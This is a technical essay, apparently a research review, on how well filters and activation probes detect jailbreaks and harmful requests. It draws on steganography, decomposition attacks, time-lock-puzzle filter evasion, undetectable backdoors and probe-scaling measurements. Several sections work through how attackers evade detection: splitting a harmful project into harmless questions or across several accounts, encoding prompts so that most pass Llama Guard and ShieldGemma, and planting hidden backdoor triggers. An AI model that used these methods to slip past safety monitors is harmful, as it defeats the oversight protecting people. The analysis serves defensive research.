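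By analogy, an attacker who trains a probe and keeps only the prompts it scores as harmless should gain less against a developer's different probe than those scores suggest. An attacker who relies completely on a poor substitute might even do worse than one who ignores it. But two networks trained for the same task still agreed well enough to give the sender most of the benefit, so using a different design gives the developer only limited protection. The analogy also leaves out feedback, since an attacker learns something about the real detector each time the developer blocks a prompt, whereas the sender in these experiments learns nothing from the warden.

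Selecting covers can look suspicious. In their study of fixed-length messages, Dworetzky and Fridrich let the sender favour images that are hard to analyse. In one simulated case, a sender with enough data to fill 15 images wanted at most a 1% chance of detection, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The sender needed 46 images with random selection and 34 with the best selection. With real images, selection saved 20% to 50%, depending on the size of the message. Beyond some point, a stronger preference made detection more likely, because a warden who knows how common hard images are can notice a collection with too many. Similarly, an attacker who writes only in a format that a probe handles badly may stand out for using it so often.

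### Harmful answers built from harmless parts

All these methods assume that each cover contains some trace of the hidden data. An attacker may instead be able to ask questions that are entirely harmless by themselves. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe the harmful result *w* as

*w* = S(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

where the *e*s are permissible answers and S is the structure that joins them. Malicious software, for instance, may consist of functions that each have ordinary uses. If the user requests each function in a separate conversation, a filter on single exchanges sees every *e* but never sees S. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov used the same idea in a novel, in which several robots each carry out a seemingly innocent task and together poison someone.

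They considered only filters that read a model's inputs and outputs, and set aside methods that use its internal representations. Reading activations wouldn't remove this blind spot, because a user who keeps S private gives the model no information about it.

The attacker's need to know S is also the main practical limit on this approach. In the extreme case, a model that will print any letter of the alphabet supplies all the parts of every dangerous document, but only someone who already knows the document can put them in order. Glukhov and colleagues therefore think the danger has to be assessed case by case. They recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as monitoring users and restricting what each user can access.

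Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much such questions help. They gave a small language model multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and let it consult a larger model protected by a text filter. If *p* is the small model's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and *p*′ its confidence afterwards, the leakage is

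*p*′ × log(*p*′/*p*)

With base-2 logarithms, a rise from 25% to 90% counts as 1.7 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts for little because the logarithm is multiplied by *p*′, and such a rise leaves the attacker almost as ignorant as before.

On the biology questions, asking for harmless parts produced an average leakage of 0.95 with one small model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for a standard jailbreak. The advantage was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons across both subjects. Asking for harmless parts also drew fewer flags, averaging 0.34 per attack with the first model against 1.15 for the jailbreak, over about six exchanges each. If flags were independent and equally likely in every exchange, about 70% of the attacks that used harmless parts would have drawn no flags, compared with 28% of the jailbreaks. These results are for a filter that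 reads text, and answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than producing a working plan.

### Limiting leakage and what it costs

A developer could try to limit the total that leaks. Glukhov and colleagues define a safeguard as (*k*, ε)-secure if the expected leakage over *k* exchanges is at most ε, whatever the attacker asks and whichever of a chosen set of prior beliefs the attacker holds. They prove that if each exchange separately leaks at most ε, then

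leakage over *k* exchanges ≤ *k*ε + a term for dependence between the answers

The dependence term is zero if the answers, given the truth the attacker wants to know, are fixed or independent of one another. It can also account for all of the leaked information. In an example by Anwar and colleagues, two bits reveal a secret only in combination, so *k*ε is zero and a limit on each answer offers no protection.

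Their example safeguard withholds answers at random. If the most revealing possible answer leaks L, the model gives its real answer with probability ε/L and otherwise returns an empty one. Suppose L is 0.5 bits, the answers are independent, and the developer wants at most 1 bit to leak over 100 exchanges. Then ε is 0.01 bits and the model answers only 2% of the time, so honest users lose 98% of the benefit on every question the safeguard covers.

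Other safeguards could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that they all face a version of this trade-off. A benign user can learn much more than ε only if they want to know something different from the attacker, or if the answers push the attacker towards a harmless conclusion. The trade-off is worst when a toxicologist and a poisoner want the same fact, because any limit on what one can learn limits the other equally.

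The theorem applies to safeguards that judge each exchange separately. A defender who keeps a user's history can judge the exchanges together, and the earlier argument about rare prompts then extends to whole histories. This extension is a new derivation. P(S) is now the share of ordinary users whose histories contain every answer a harmful project needs. An attacker who uses one account must have such a history, so the relative entropy D(Q||P) between attackers' and ordinary users' histories is at least log2(1/P(S)).

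If a project needs three answers and one user in 100 asks for each of them independently, one user in a million asks for all three, which gives at least 19.9 bits. Real interests are correlated, however. If half the people who ask for the first answer also ask for the other two, one user in 200 asks for all three and the minimum falls to 7.6 bits. A detector that may flag 0.1% of users can then catch at most a fifth of the attackers who copy those users. The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who divides the three questions among three accounts.

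### Trying again after a failure

Attackers also send many prompts because most of their attempts fail. Suppose each attempt succeeds without being noticed with probability *s*, draws a flag with probability *q*, and otherwise fails quietly. If attempts are independent and the first flag ends the attack, the chance of success before a flag is

*s* + (1 − *s* − *q*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *q*)²*s* + … = *s*/(*s* + *q*)

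Attempts that fail without being flagged slow the attack but don't change its chance of success. If each attempt has a probability *s* = 1% of succeeding unnoticed and *q* = 4% of being flagged, the attacker succeeds before being flagged 20% of the time, and the attack lasts 20 attempts on average. Halving both probabilities doubles the average length and leaves the 20% unchanged. To hold the attacker's overall chance of success to 1%, the detector must flag attempts 99 times as often as they succeed unnoticed.

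A low success rate therefore helps the defender greatly if flags have consequences. If every attempt had an *s* of about one in 113,000, the rate of serious vulnerabilities in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a detector with *q* = 0.1% would stop the attacker before any attempt succeeded more than 99% of the time. A *q* of 0.1% is no higher than a typical false-alarm rate, so this would work even if the attempts looked ordinary. But skilled attackers probably have a much higher *s* than the average across all attempts, and it rises as they learn from their failures.

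The difficulty is that ordinary users also accumulate flags. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per prompt, 63% of users who send 1,000 prompts get at least one. If the developer waits for three flags before acting, the figure falls to 8%, but the attacker's chance rises to

1 − (*q*/(*s* + *q*))³

In the 20% example, that chance is 49%. An attacker who can open three accounts has the same chance against a developer who closes each account at its first flag, and with ten accounts the chance rises to 89%. A developer's ability to connect accounts to people may therefore matter as much as the probe's accuracy.

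### How many queries an attacker needs

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a minimum number of queries for any attack. Let T be a property that the attacker wants to learn, I the largest amount of information about T, in bits, that one reply can reveal, and ε the failure rate that the attacker will accept. Their theorem states that the number of queries N satisfies

N ≥ log2(1/ε)/I

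They tested it on seven language models with three kinds of attack: extracting a developer's hidden instructions, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. For attacks that adapted to the model's replies, they plotted N against I on logarithmic scales. Each model's average slope was between −1.03 and −0.97, close to the −1 expected from an inverse relationship. Attacks that didn't adapt had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the model's token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning.

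Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, though they report a *p*-value of 0.039 for one task on DeepSeek-R1. One such value is unsurprising when three tasks are tested on each of seven models.

However, the theorem is false. Suppose T is the result of a fair coin toss and the model's reply states it truthfully. One reply reveals 1 bit, so I = 1, and one query is enough to learn T with certainty, but the theorem requires at least ten for a failure rate of 0.1%. The theorem also fails when replies are noisy. If each reply is independently correct 90% of the time, I is 0.53 bits and the theorem requires 19 queries for the same failure rate, but a majority vote over nine replies is wrong only 0.09% of the time.

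The last step of the proof is wrong. Fano's inequality does imply that the total information N × I must be at least H(T), the attacker's initial uncertainty about T, minus the uncertainty that remains when the attacker errs at rate ε. The proof bounds this remaining uncertainty below log2(1/ε), but then drops H(T) and uses log2(1/ε) as a lower limit on N × I. This doesn't follow, because an upper limit on what remains unknown can't serve as a lower limit on what the attacker has to learn.

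For a fair yes-or-no property, Fano's inequality supports only

N ≥ (1 − h(ε))/I

where h(ε) = −ε log2 ε − (1 − ε) log2(1 − ε). This never exceeds 1/I, however small ε becomes. When T has K equally likely values, it gives

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log2 K − 1)/I

which Kaneko and Baldwin also derive. With a million possible values, ε = 1% and half a bit per reply, the attacker needs at least 38 queries. Their simpler formula is valid when K is large enough for this bound to exceed it, as it may be for a long set of hidden instructions. It isn't valid in general for the yes-or-no property that they use to describe a jailbreak.

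The measured slopes don't confirm the theorem's dependence on ε either. The valid bounds are also proportional to 1/I, so a slope of −1 fits them equally well. The experiments do support the practical finding that attacks take fewer queries when replies reveal more.

A jailbreaker needs only one harmful answer, and no bound on information rules out getting it by luck on the first attempt. Fano's inequality is more relevant to an attacker who wants to learn which detector a developer uses. If there are a million equally likely detectors and each reply reveals only whether the detector blocked the prompt, identifying the right one with 99% confidence takes at least 19 queries. This is a weak obstacle, and an attacker may find a prompt that passes long before identifying the detector.

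## Hiding that relies on the detector's limited computing power

The limits based on relative entropy and total variation distance hold even for a detector with unlimited computing power. A real detector has limited time and computing power, so an attacker may escape detection even when P and Q are far apart, as long as every test that separates them takes too long to run.

### Distributions that no fast test can separate

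Suppose ordinary messages are strings of 1,000 truly random bits, and Alice's are strings of the same length from a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed. Alice can send at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000 possible strings, so D(Q||P) is at least 872 bits and TV is almost exactly 1. A warden with unlimited time could catch her by trying every seed. At a trillion seeds a second, this would take about ten billion billion years, and if the generator is secure, no faster method does noticeably better than guessing.

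Cryptographers describe this with a version of TV restricted to detectors that run in polynomial time. A detector's advantage is its recall minus its false-alarm rate, and TV is the largest advantage any detector can have. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time detector has a negligible advantage. A polynomial-time detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter λ, such as the length of a key, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1/λ^*c* for every constant *c*. If two distributions are computationally indistinguishable, α + β is at least 1 minus a negligible amount for every polynomial-time detector, whatever the value of TV.

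Hopper, Langford and von Ahn used this idea in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002) to redefine the warden's task. Their warden knows the hiding method, the history of the conversation and the distribution of innocent messages, and he chooses the messages that Alice hides. The only things he doesn't know are the key and whether she is hiding anything. A method is secure if no such warden can efficiently tell Alice's letters from innocent ones.

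Rejection sampling is one way to meet this definition. Alice and Bob share the key to a function that assigns a bit to every possible letter, and the bits look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Alice drafts ordinary letters until one has the bit she wants, which takes two drafts on average, and sends that one. A short key is enough for many messages, whereas the Bible-verse scheme used up one secret bit for each hidden bit.

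Hopper and colleagues proved that such hiding is possible if and only if one-way functions exist and Alice can draw samples of innocent communication. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, although nobody has proved it.

If Alice and Bob have never shared a secret, they can hide messages only from a warden with limited computing power. Von Ahn and Hopper explain in *Public Key Steganography* (2004) that this is impossible information-theoretically but achievable under standard cryptographic assumptions. But Bob still has a private key, which a language model normally lacks.

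### The cost of finding an innocent-looking message

Rejection sampling gets expensive when Alice wants to hide many bits in one letter. If she wants *w* bits, the shared function assigns each letter one of 2^*w* values, and she needs about 2^*w* drafts to find the right one. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, proved that she can't do much better if all she can do is draw samples. When the method is nearly perfectly reliable and secure, the minimum is about

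2^*w* / (2e) samples per letter

where e is about 2.718. To hide 20 bits in one letter, she needs at least 193,000 samples on average, and their own method uses about a million. If she hides one bit in each of 20 letters, she needs only about 40.

The proof has two steps. First, if Alice knows nothing about innocent letters except the samples she has seen, any letter she invents may be one that no innocent prisoner would write, and a warden who knows the distribution can catch her. A secure sender therefore almost always sends one of her samples. Second, Bob decodes each letter to one message, so *N* samples cover at most *N* of the 2^*w* possible messages. Unless *N* is a substantial fraction of 2^*w*, probably none of her samples decodes to the message she wants to send.

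A jailbreaker faces a similar computing burden when drawing ordinary prompts at random until one gets a harmful answer. If S is the set of prompts that get a harmful answer and P(S) is their share of ordinary prompts, as in the earlier argument about rare prompts, the search takes 1/P(S) draws on average. The prompts it finds follow P within S, so D(Q||P) is exactly log2(1/P(S)), the smallest value possible for an attacker who always succeeds. The search therefore takes 2^D(Q||P) draws on average, or a million if P(S) is one in a million. This comparison is a new derivation, not a published result.

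The jailbreaker gets less for their effort than Alice does. Alice uses the key to check each draft in private, whereas the jailbreaker has to try each prompt on the model or a copy of it. The key also scrambles which letters stand for which message, so Alice's finished letters are spread over all the letters an innocent prisoner might send. The jailbreaker's prompts all lie in S, so a detector that recognises S still catches them.

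Neither figure is a lower limit for someone who understands the cover. Dedić and colleagues point out that senders who use knowledge of the channel can be much more efficient. People know how to write a question, so an attacker can compose a prompt in S directly, without the sampling that a blind search requires.

### Time-lock puzzles and fast filters

A jailbreaker may have no key, but the model usually has far more computing power than a filter placed in front of it. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work on filters discussed earlier, proves a theorem based on this difference. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take *t* steps to solve. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed such puzzles in 1996 as a way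 to keep a message unreadable until a later time.

The theorem starts with any language model M and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is another model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts with these properties:

- For every request in a chosen set of harmful ones, an adversarial prompt gets nearly the same answers from M′ as the plain request would get from M.
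- M′ treats almost every innocent prompt exactly as M does.
- No input filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones with more than a small advantage.

Since M′ almost never treats an innocent prompt as a harmful request, P(S) is tiny as long as M itself answers innocent prompts safely. P and Q then barely overlap, so a detector with enough computing time could catch nearly every attack with very few false alarms. The filter fails only because it has too little computing time to do the same.

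"Much faster" here means that the filter takes fewer than about *t*^ε steps, where ε is some constant below 1. If ε were 1/2 and *t* were a trillion, the theorem would cover only filters that take well under a million steps. It doesn't cover a filter that always uses 1% of the model's steps, because *t*/100 exceeds *t*^ε once *t* is large. Ball and colleagues point to guard models such as Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters and is far smaller than the leading chatbots, but the theorem requires more than a fixed ratio of sizes. Cryptographers believe that solving the best-known puzzle without its maker's secret takes a number of steps proportional to *t*, so a smaller gap may be enough in practice.

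The theorem also needs a specially built model. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress in *Lecture 18*, from their notes for an MIT course, that the theorem does not show that an existing, honestly trained model can be jailbroken. In reply to a related objection, Ball and colleagues note that the attacker and M′ share no secret, so any user could trigger the harmful behaviour. They add that a filter imposed from outside, such as by a regulator, has to work for every model. Both points are correct, but someone still has to build a model that looks for puzzles, solves them and obeys the result.

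Innocent prompts must also vary enough to encode a puzzle. A prompt chosen from a list of 1,000 Bible verses can carry only about 10 bits, while a puzzle with keys of ordinary length takes thousands. The puzzle therefore needs far more bits than the request it hides, which may take only 20.

The attacker also has to know how innocent prompts are distributed. Ball and colleagues consider this easy for a chatbot with millions of users, because the attacker only needs to imitate some of them. But a filter can block a rare group completely and still raise few false alarms. If the imitated users send 0.05% of all prompts, a filter allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can flag all of their prompts, along with the attacker's copies.

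Even under all these assumptions, the theorem only guarantees that the filter's advantage is below an inverse power of λ, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it is negligible. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a defender who gains a little evidence from each prompt and combines it over a very large number of prompts.

Ball and colleagues also tested two text filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. About 34% passed Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters, and 79% passed ShieldGemma, which has 2 billion. When the researchers encoded the prompts in simple ways, 66% to 88% passed Llama Guard 2 and 78% to 92% passed ShieldGemma. These encodings are much easier to undo than a time-lock puzzle, and a model with 8 billion parameters could probably learn to read at least some of them, so the results may show a gap in the filters' training rather than a limit on their computing power. Passing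 a filter also doesn't mean that the model gave a harmful answer, and Ball and colleagues give only two examples for a leading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Reading activations after the model has done the work

A detector that reads activations can avoid the theorem because it doesn't have to solve the puzzle itself. M′ has to recover the harmful request before answering it, and the detector can then examine the request directly in M′'s intermediate results. The probe itself may need very little computation, but the detector as a whole also uses all of the model's computation, so it is no longer much faster than the model.

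A probe that reads only the end of the prompt may run too early. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes a prompt's tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. To carry out a chain of dependent steps longer than those layers allow, it has to write intermediate results as new tokens.

In the earlier preprint, Ball and colleagues described their general message as being that harmful inputs can't be filtered without access to the model's internals. In the published version, they conclude that filtering needs both that access and computing resources comparable to the model's. Having both doesn't guarantee success. Gluch and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but that such a filter might still be fooled by inputs designed for it.

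They also object that if a separate filter were as capable as the model, developers could use it in the model's place and would find it just as hard to make trustworthy. A probe largely avoids this objection because it uses the model's own ability to decode a request and adds only a small classifier. The classifier still has to recognise a harmful request once the model has decoded it.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* contains a related theorem that also assumes the evaluator can't see inside the model. In the theorem, a model misbehaves only when the first part of its input equals a secret function of the second. The function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An evaluator who can only send inputs and read outputs can't efficiently find such an input. The proof would fail if the evaluator could compute the function, because they could choose the second part at random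 and calculate the first. Someone who can read the weights may be able to extract the function and do this.

### Harm that takes too long to judge

For filters on answers, the hard calculation is instead judging harm. Ball and colleagues prove that for some models and standards of harm, no efficient filter of this kind works. The standard of harm represents what eventually happens in the world, and evaluating it may take far more computation than either the model or the filter can perform.

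This obstacle remains even after the model has finished. In the proof's example, the model conceals harmful content in an innocent-looking answer, so its activations might still reveal that content. But in the earlier business plan example, the model may never have worked out the effect on clients, and no probe can read a conclusion that the model didn't reach. Ball and colleagues write that sometimes the only way to judge an output is to carry it out.

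If a user can follow dangerous instructions as soon as they read them, a judge with similar knowledge can usually recognise that they are dangerous. The theorem is more worrying for long plans, complicated software and advice whose effects appear only later.

### When the adversary also controls the weights

Cryptographers have proved stronger results about backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor in the classifier, then secretly sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval.

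Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the classifier, and a valid signature overrides the usual decision. Without the key, even someone with the full code cannot efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. But the code may reveal the check, so the backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden only from someone limited to queries.

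The second construction hides the backdoor from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple training method for networks with one hidden layer, which chooses the hidden features at random and trains only the output weights. The company follows this method exactly but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient test can tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one other kind of one-hidden-layer network, and leave open whether the approach extends to training methods that adjust all the weights.

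These theorems are about detecting whether a model has a backdoor. A detector that watches prompts has the easier task of deciding whether the current input is a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence that works on each input as it arrives. It averages the classifier's output over many slightly altered copies of the input, which cancels the effect of a small trigger if the correct answers change smoothly. An adversary who knows how large the alterations are can prepare a larger trigger.

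Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study the easier question as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks a function *f* with yes-or-no outputs and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker produces a second function *f*\* that differs from *f* on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must say which it received. If the attacker could choose the trigger, *f* and *f*\* would be interchangeable and the defender could do no better than guess.

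With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the attacker's class of functions can fit. The defender trains several new functions on samples of the suspect function's outputs, then takes a vote of their outputs on the input. The samples are small enough that most contain no altered input, so the vote usually matches the original function. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the defender identifies the input as the trigger. The proof gives an error rate of about 15*d*ε, or 1.5% when *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million.

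For neural networks, *d* is roughly the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own work. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 1% error rate would then require an ε of about one in 12 trillion, and the defender would have to train many new models to check one input.

A fast defence exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, there is no fast defence for the class of all functions that a computer can evaluate quickly. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. An attacker can change a single output and use obfuscation to hide the change, so that a fast defender with the complete program does at most negligibly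 better than guessing.

Christiano and colleagues also found that inspecting the computation works very well for decision trees, though nobody has a comparable proof for large neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to its input until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of random inputs reach a leaf that is 20 or more questions deep. Suppose the altered tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2^40. The trigger's paths through the two trees must then contain at least 40 questions in total, because with shorter paths the trees would differ on more inputs. The original path is almost always shorter than 20 questions, so the altered one must be longer than 20. A defender who flags every input that takes 20 or more questions therefore catches at least 99.9% of triggers, with a false-alarm rate of at most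 about 0.1%. Like a probe, this defence uses a trace of how the function processed one input, and it takes no longer than a single evaluation.

Whether a backdoor can be hidden also depends on how it enters the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model a secret rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. Such an attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

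Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on one number in a list of 16, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both accuracies stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the defender needs representative examples of triggers, which may be hard to obtain.

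### An attacker who controls only the prompt

All the results in which hiding succeeds give the adversary some control over the model.

| Result | What the adversary controls | What the detector can't do efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues, input filters | The model and the prompts | Recognise harmful prompts from outside, using much less computation than the model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Find a trigger, or detect the backdoor through queries |
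| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The random numbers used in training | Detect the backdoor, even with the weights and training data |
| Christiano and colleagues, obfuscation | The function itself | Recognise a trigger, even with the complete program |

An attacker who can only write prompts can't put a signature check, a hidden pattern or an obfuscated program into the weights. The developer chose the weights, so the attacker has to use whatever the model learned in training. A secret in the prompt doesn't help either, because a white-box defender can read it. Kaneko makes this point about backdoor keys that arrive with the input.

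An attacker can describe a procedure in the prompt for a capable model to follow, which gives the attacker some of the abilities of M′ without changing the weights. But the description is visible in the prompt, and it will pass unnoticed only if ordinary users send similar descriptions often enough. The model also has to carry out the procedure correctly, and a detector can read the result from the activations or the written reasoning.

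The encouraging results don't carry over directly either. In the game Christiano and colleagues studied, voting works because the newly trained functions haven't learned the attacker's change. A jailbreak uses abilities the model learned in ordinary training, so newly trained copies would probably respond to it the same way. ARC raises a similar doubt about using this defence against a model that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, since retraining could produce the same problem.

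None of these theorems settles whether a small probe can recognise every harmful request that an honestly trained model has decoded, so this has to be measured. Honest training gives the model no incentive to encrypt its activations, but it also gives no incentive to arrange them conveniently for a probe. ARC observes that most trained networks remain largely obfuscated to the people who study them, even though nobody set out to obscure them.

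The backdoor results apply to a developer who builds on weights that someone else trained. The developer might train a probe on the model's ordinary activations and find that it works well in every test, while the original trainer knows a trigger that none of the tests contain.

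## How trained detectors perform, with and without adaptive attackers

Only measurements can show how often a trained probe misses a harmful prompt that it could have recognised from the model's activations. Some measurements are of internal detectors, which read those activations. Others are of external classifiers, separate models that read only text, so these classifiers' failures are weak evidence about white-box detectors.

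Studies of detectors often report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random benign one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses. The error, E, is 1 − AUROC.

### Larger models and more labels

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how E falls as the model grows and as the developer labels more examples. They trained internal probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labeled examples per probe. They tested two types of probe, a linear one that reads a single layer at the last token and one designed by Cunningham and colleagues that reads every layer at every token.

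A classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 public safety datasets, so a probe could do well on them by spotting keywords. Wu and Wei therefore built six new datasets from pairs of prompts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair has a harmful prompt about which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes and a harmless one about stage money. For the jailbreak dataset, they put both prompts in each pair into the same wrapper, chosen from 257 public jailbreak templates and four simple encodings, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the wrapper.

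With a million labels, the error followed a power law in *N*, the number of parameters in billions:

E = A × *N*^(−α)

Here α is an exponent, not a false-alarm rate. The table shows the values the law gives for the every-layer probe on the Qwen2.5 family, except in the last column, which is a direct measurement.

| Where the request appears | A | Exponent α | Error, 0.5B model | Error, 72B model | Labels needed for E = 0.10, 72B model |
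|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 0.054 | 0.412 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 120 |
| In a planted instruction | 0.093 | 0.189 | 0.106 | 0.041 | 1,300 |
| In a jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.199 | 0.071 | 20,000 |

Requests are much harder to detect inside a jailbreak than when stated plainly, even though the requests themselves are largely the same. In the largest model, the jailbreak raises the error almost eightfold. Halving the error takes a model about five times as large for plain requests, but about 28 times as large for jailbreaks. No Qwen2.5 model got its error on jailbreaks down to 0.05, even with a million labels.

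A second law describes the effect of *D*, the number of labels:

E(*N*, *D*) = E(*N*) + (0.5 − E(*N*)) × B / (B + *D*√*N*)

Here E(*N*) is the error from the first law. The error is 0.5 with no labels and falls halfway from there to E(*N*) after B/√*N* labels. For jailbreaks B is 2,135, so this takes about 3,000 labels in the smallest model and 250 in the largest.

This law predicts errors better than it predicts how many labels are needed, because the curve is nearly flat towards the end. For the 72-billion-parameter model, it implies that about 3,400 labels would reduce the jailbreak error to 0.10, but the probe needed 20,000.

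The probes' learning curves had mostly levelled off by a million labels, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain most of the remaining error. More complex probes didn't help either, though Wu and Wei tried them on only one task, recognising false statements. Replacing the linear last-token probe with small neural networks changed average AUROC by less than 0.005.

Smaller models had higher errors, but not because the text lacked evidence. Every model read the same prompts, so the distance between the harmful and harmless ones didn't vary with model size. Larger models turn more of the evidence in the text into a form that a probe can use. Wu and Wei fitted formulas that allowed some error to remain at unlimited model size, and they estimated this remaining error to be at or very near zero on all six tasks.

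The choice of layer also affects a probe's error. On the false-statement task, the best layer for a single-layer probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. Using the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest. Khatri and colleagues' simple probe used the last layer.

The probes' error on jailbreaks would probably be higher for new attacks, because the same wrappers appeared in training and testing and nobody had adapted them to the probes. On the other hand, a fifth of the test prompts were encoded, and small models may be unable to read them. The exponent also varies between model families. On the false-statement task, doubling a model's size cut the error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but only 7% in Ministral-3.

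### From an error to a distance

An error measured this way also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between harmful and benign prompts. This conversion is a new derivation and does not come from Wu and Wei.

A detector's ROC curve plots its recall against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve, and E is the area above it. J is the largest amount by which the detector's recall exceeds its false-alarm rate at any threshold. TV is the largest such difference that any detector can achieve, so TV is at least J.

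Recall can exceed neither 100% nor the false-alarm rate plus J. The area above the curve must therefore include a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − J. Since that triangle has an area of (1 − J)²/2,

J ≥ 1 − √(2E)

There is also an upper limit on J if higher scores always mean stronger evidence of harm. The curve then never bends upwards, so it lies on or above the two straight lines that join its ends to the point where the difference is J. The area above those lines is (1 − J)/2, which gives

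J ≤ 1 − 2E

On the false-statement task, the probe on the largest model had an error of 0.056, so its J is between 0.67 and 0.89. The TV between true and false statements is therefore at least 0.67. The upper bound of 0.89 applies only to this probe, and a better detector could exceed it. For jailbreaks, the error was 0.071, so J is between 0.62 and 0.86.

AUROC is much less informative about performance at the low false-alarm rates that developers need. With an error of 0.071, recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.7% to 86%. At the lower extreme, recall rises steadily with the false-alarm rate and reaches 100% only when the detector flags 14% of benign prompts. At the upper extreme, the detector catches 86% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate near zero but can't distinguish the rest from benign prompts.

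Wu and Wei also fitted their laws to the miss rate at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the fit was about as close. So performance at strict thresholds seems to improve predictably with size and labels too.

These distances compare harmful and harmless requests inside the same jailbreak template. In ordinary traffic, few harmless requests come in such a template, so the template would give a detector extra evidence.

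### Prompts unlike the training examples

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers can't collect examples of every kind of prompt that users will send, so the researchers tested the probes on prompts that all differed in some way from the training data. The simplest probe averaged a linear score over all the tokens. The one they selected for further study scored stretches of ten tokens and kept the highest result. They compared both probes with an external classifier, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to read the text and judge it.

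| Test prompts | Simple linear probe (internal) | Selected probe (internal) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (external) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Misses** | | | |
| Direct harmful requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
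| Harmful requests in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Conversations that become harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Reworded harmful requests | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The two probes read the same model's activations, yet one missed 70.5% of the known jailbreaks and the other 2.4%.

Training data made an equally large difference. A third probe, trained only on short examples, missed 87.9% of the harmful requests in very long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues added long examples to the training data, a probe of the same design missed 1.3%, but training required 22 times the resources.

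Chance also affected the results. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on a separate set of validation prompts, but another of the 100 often did much better on the test prompts.

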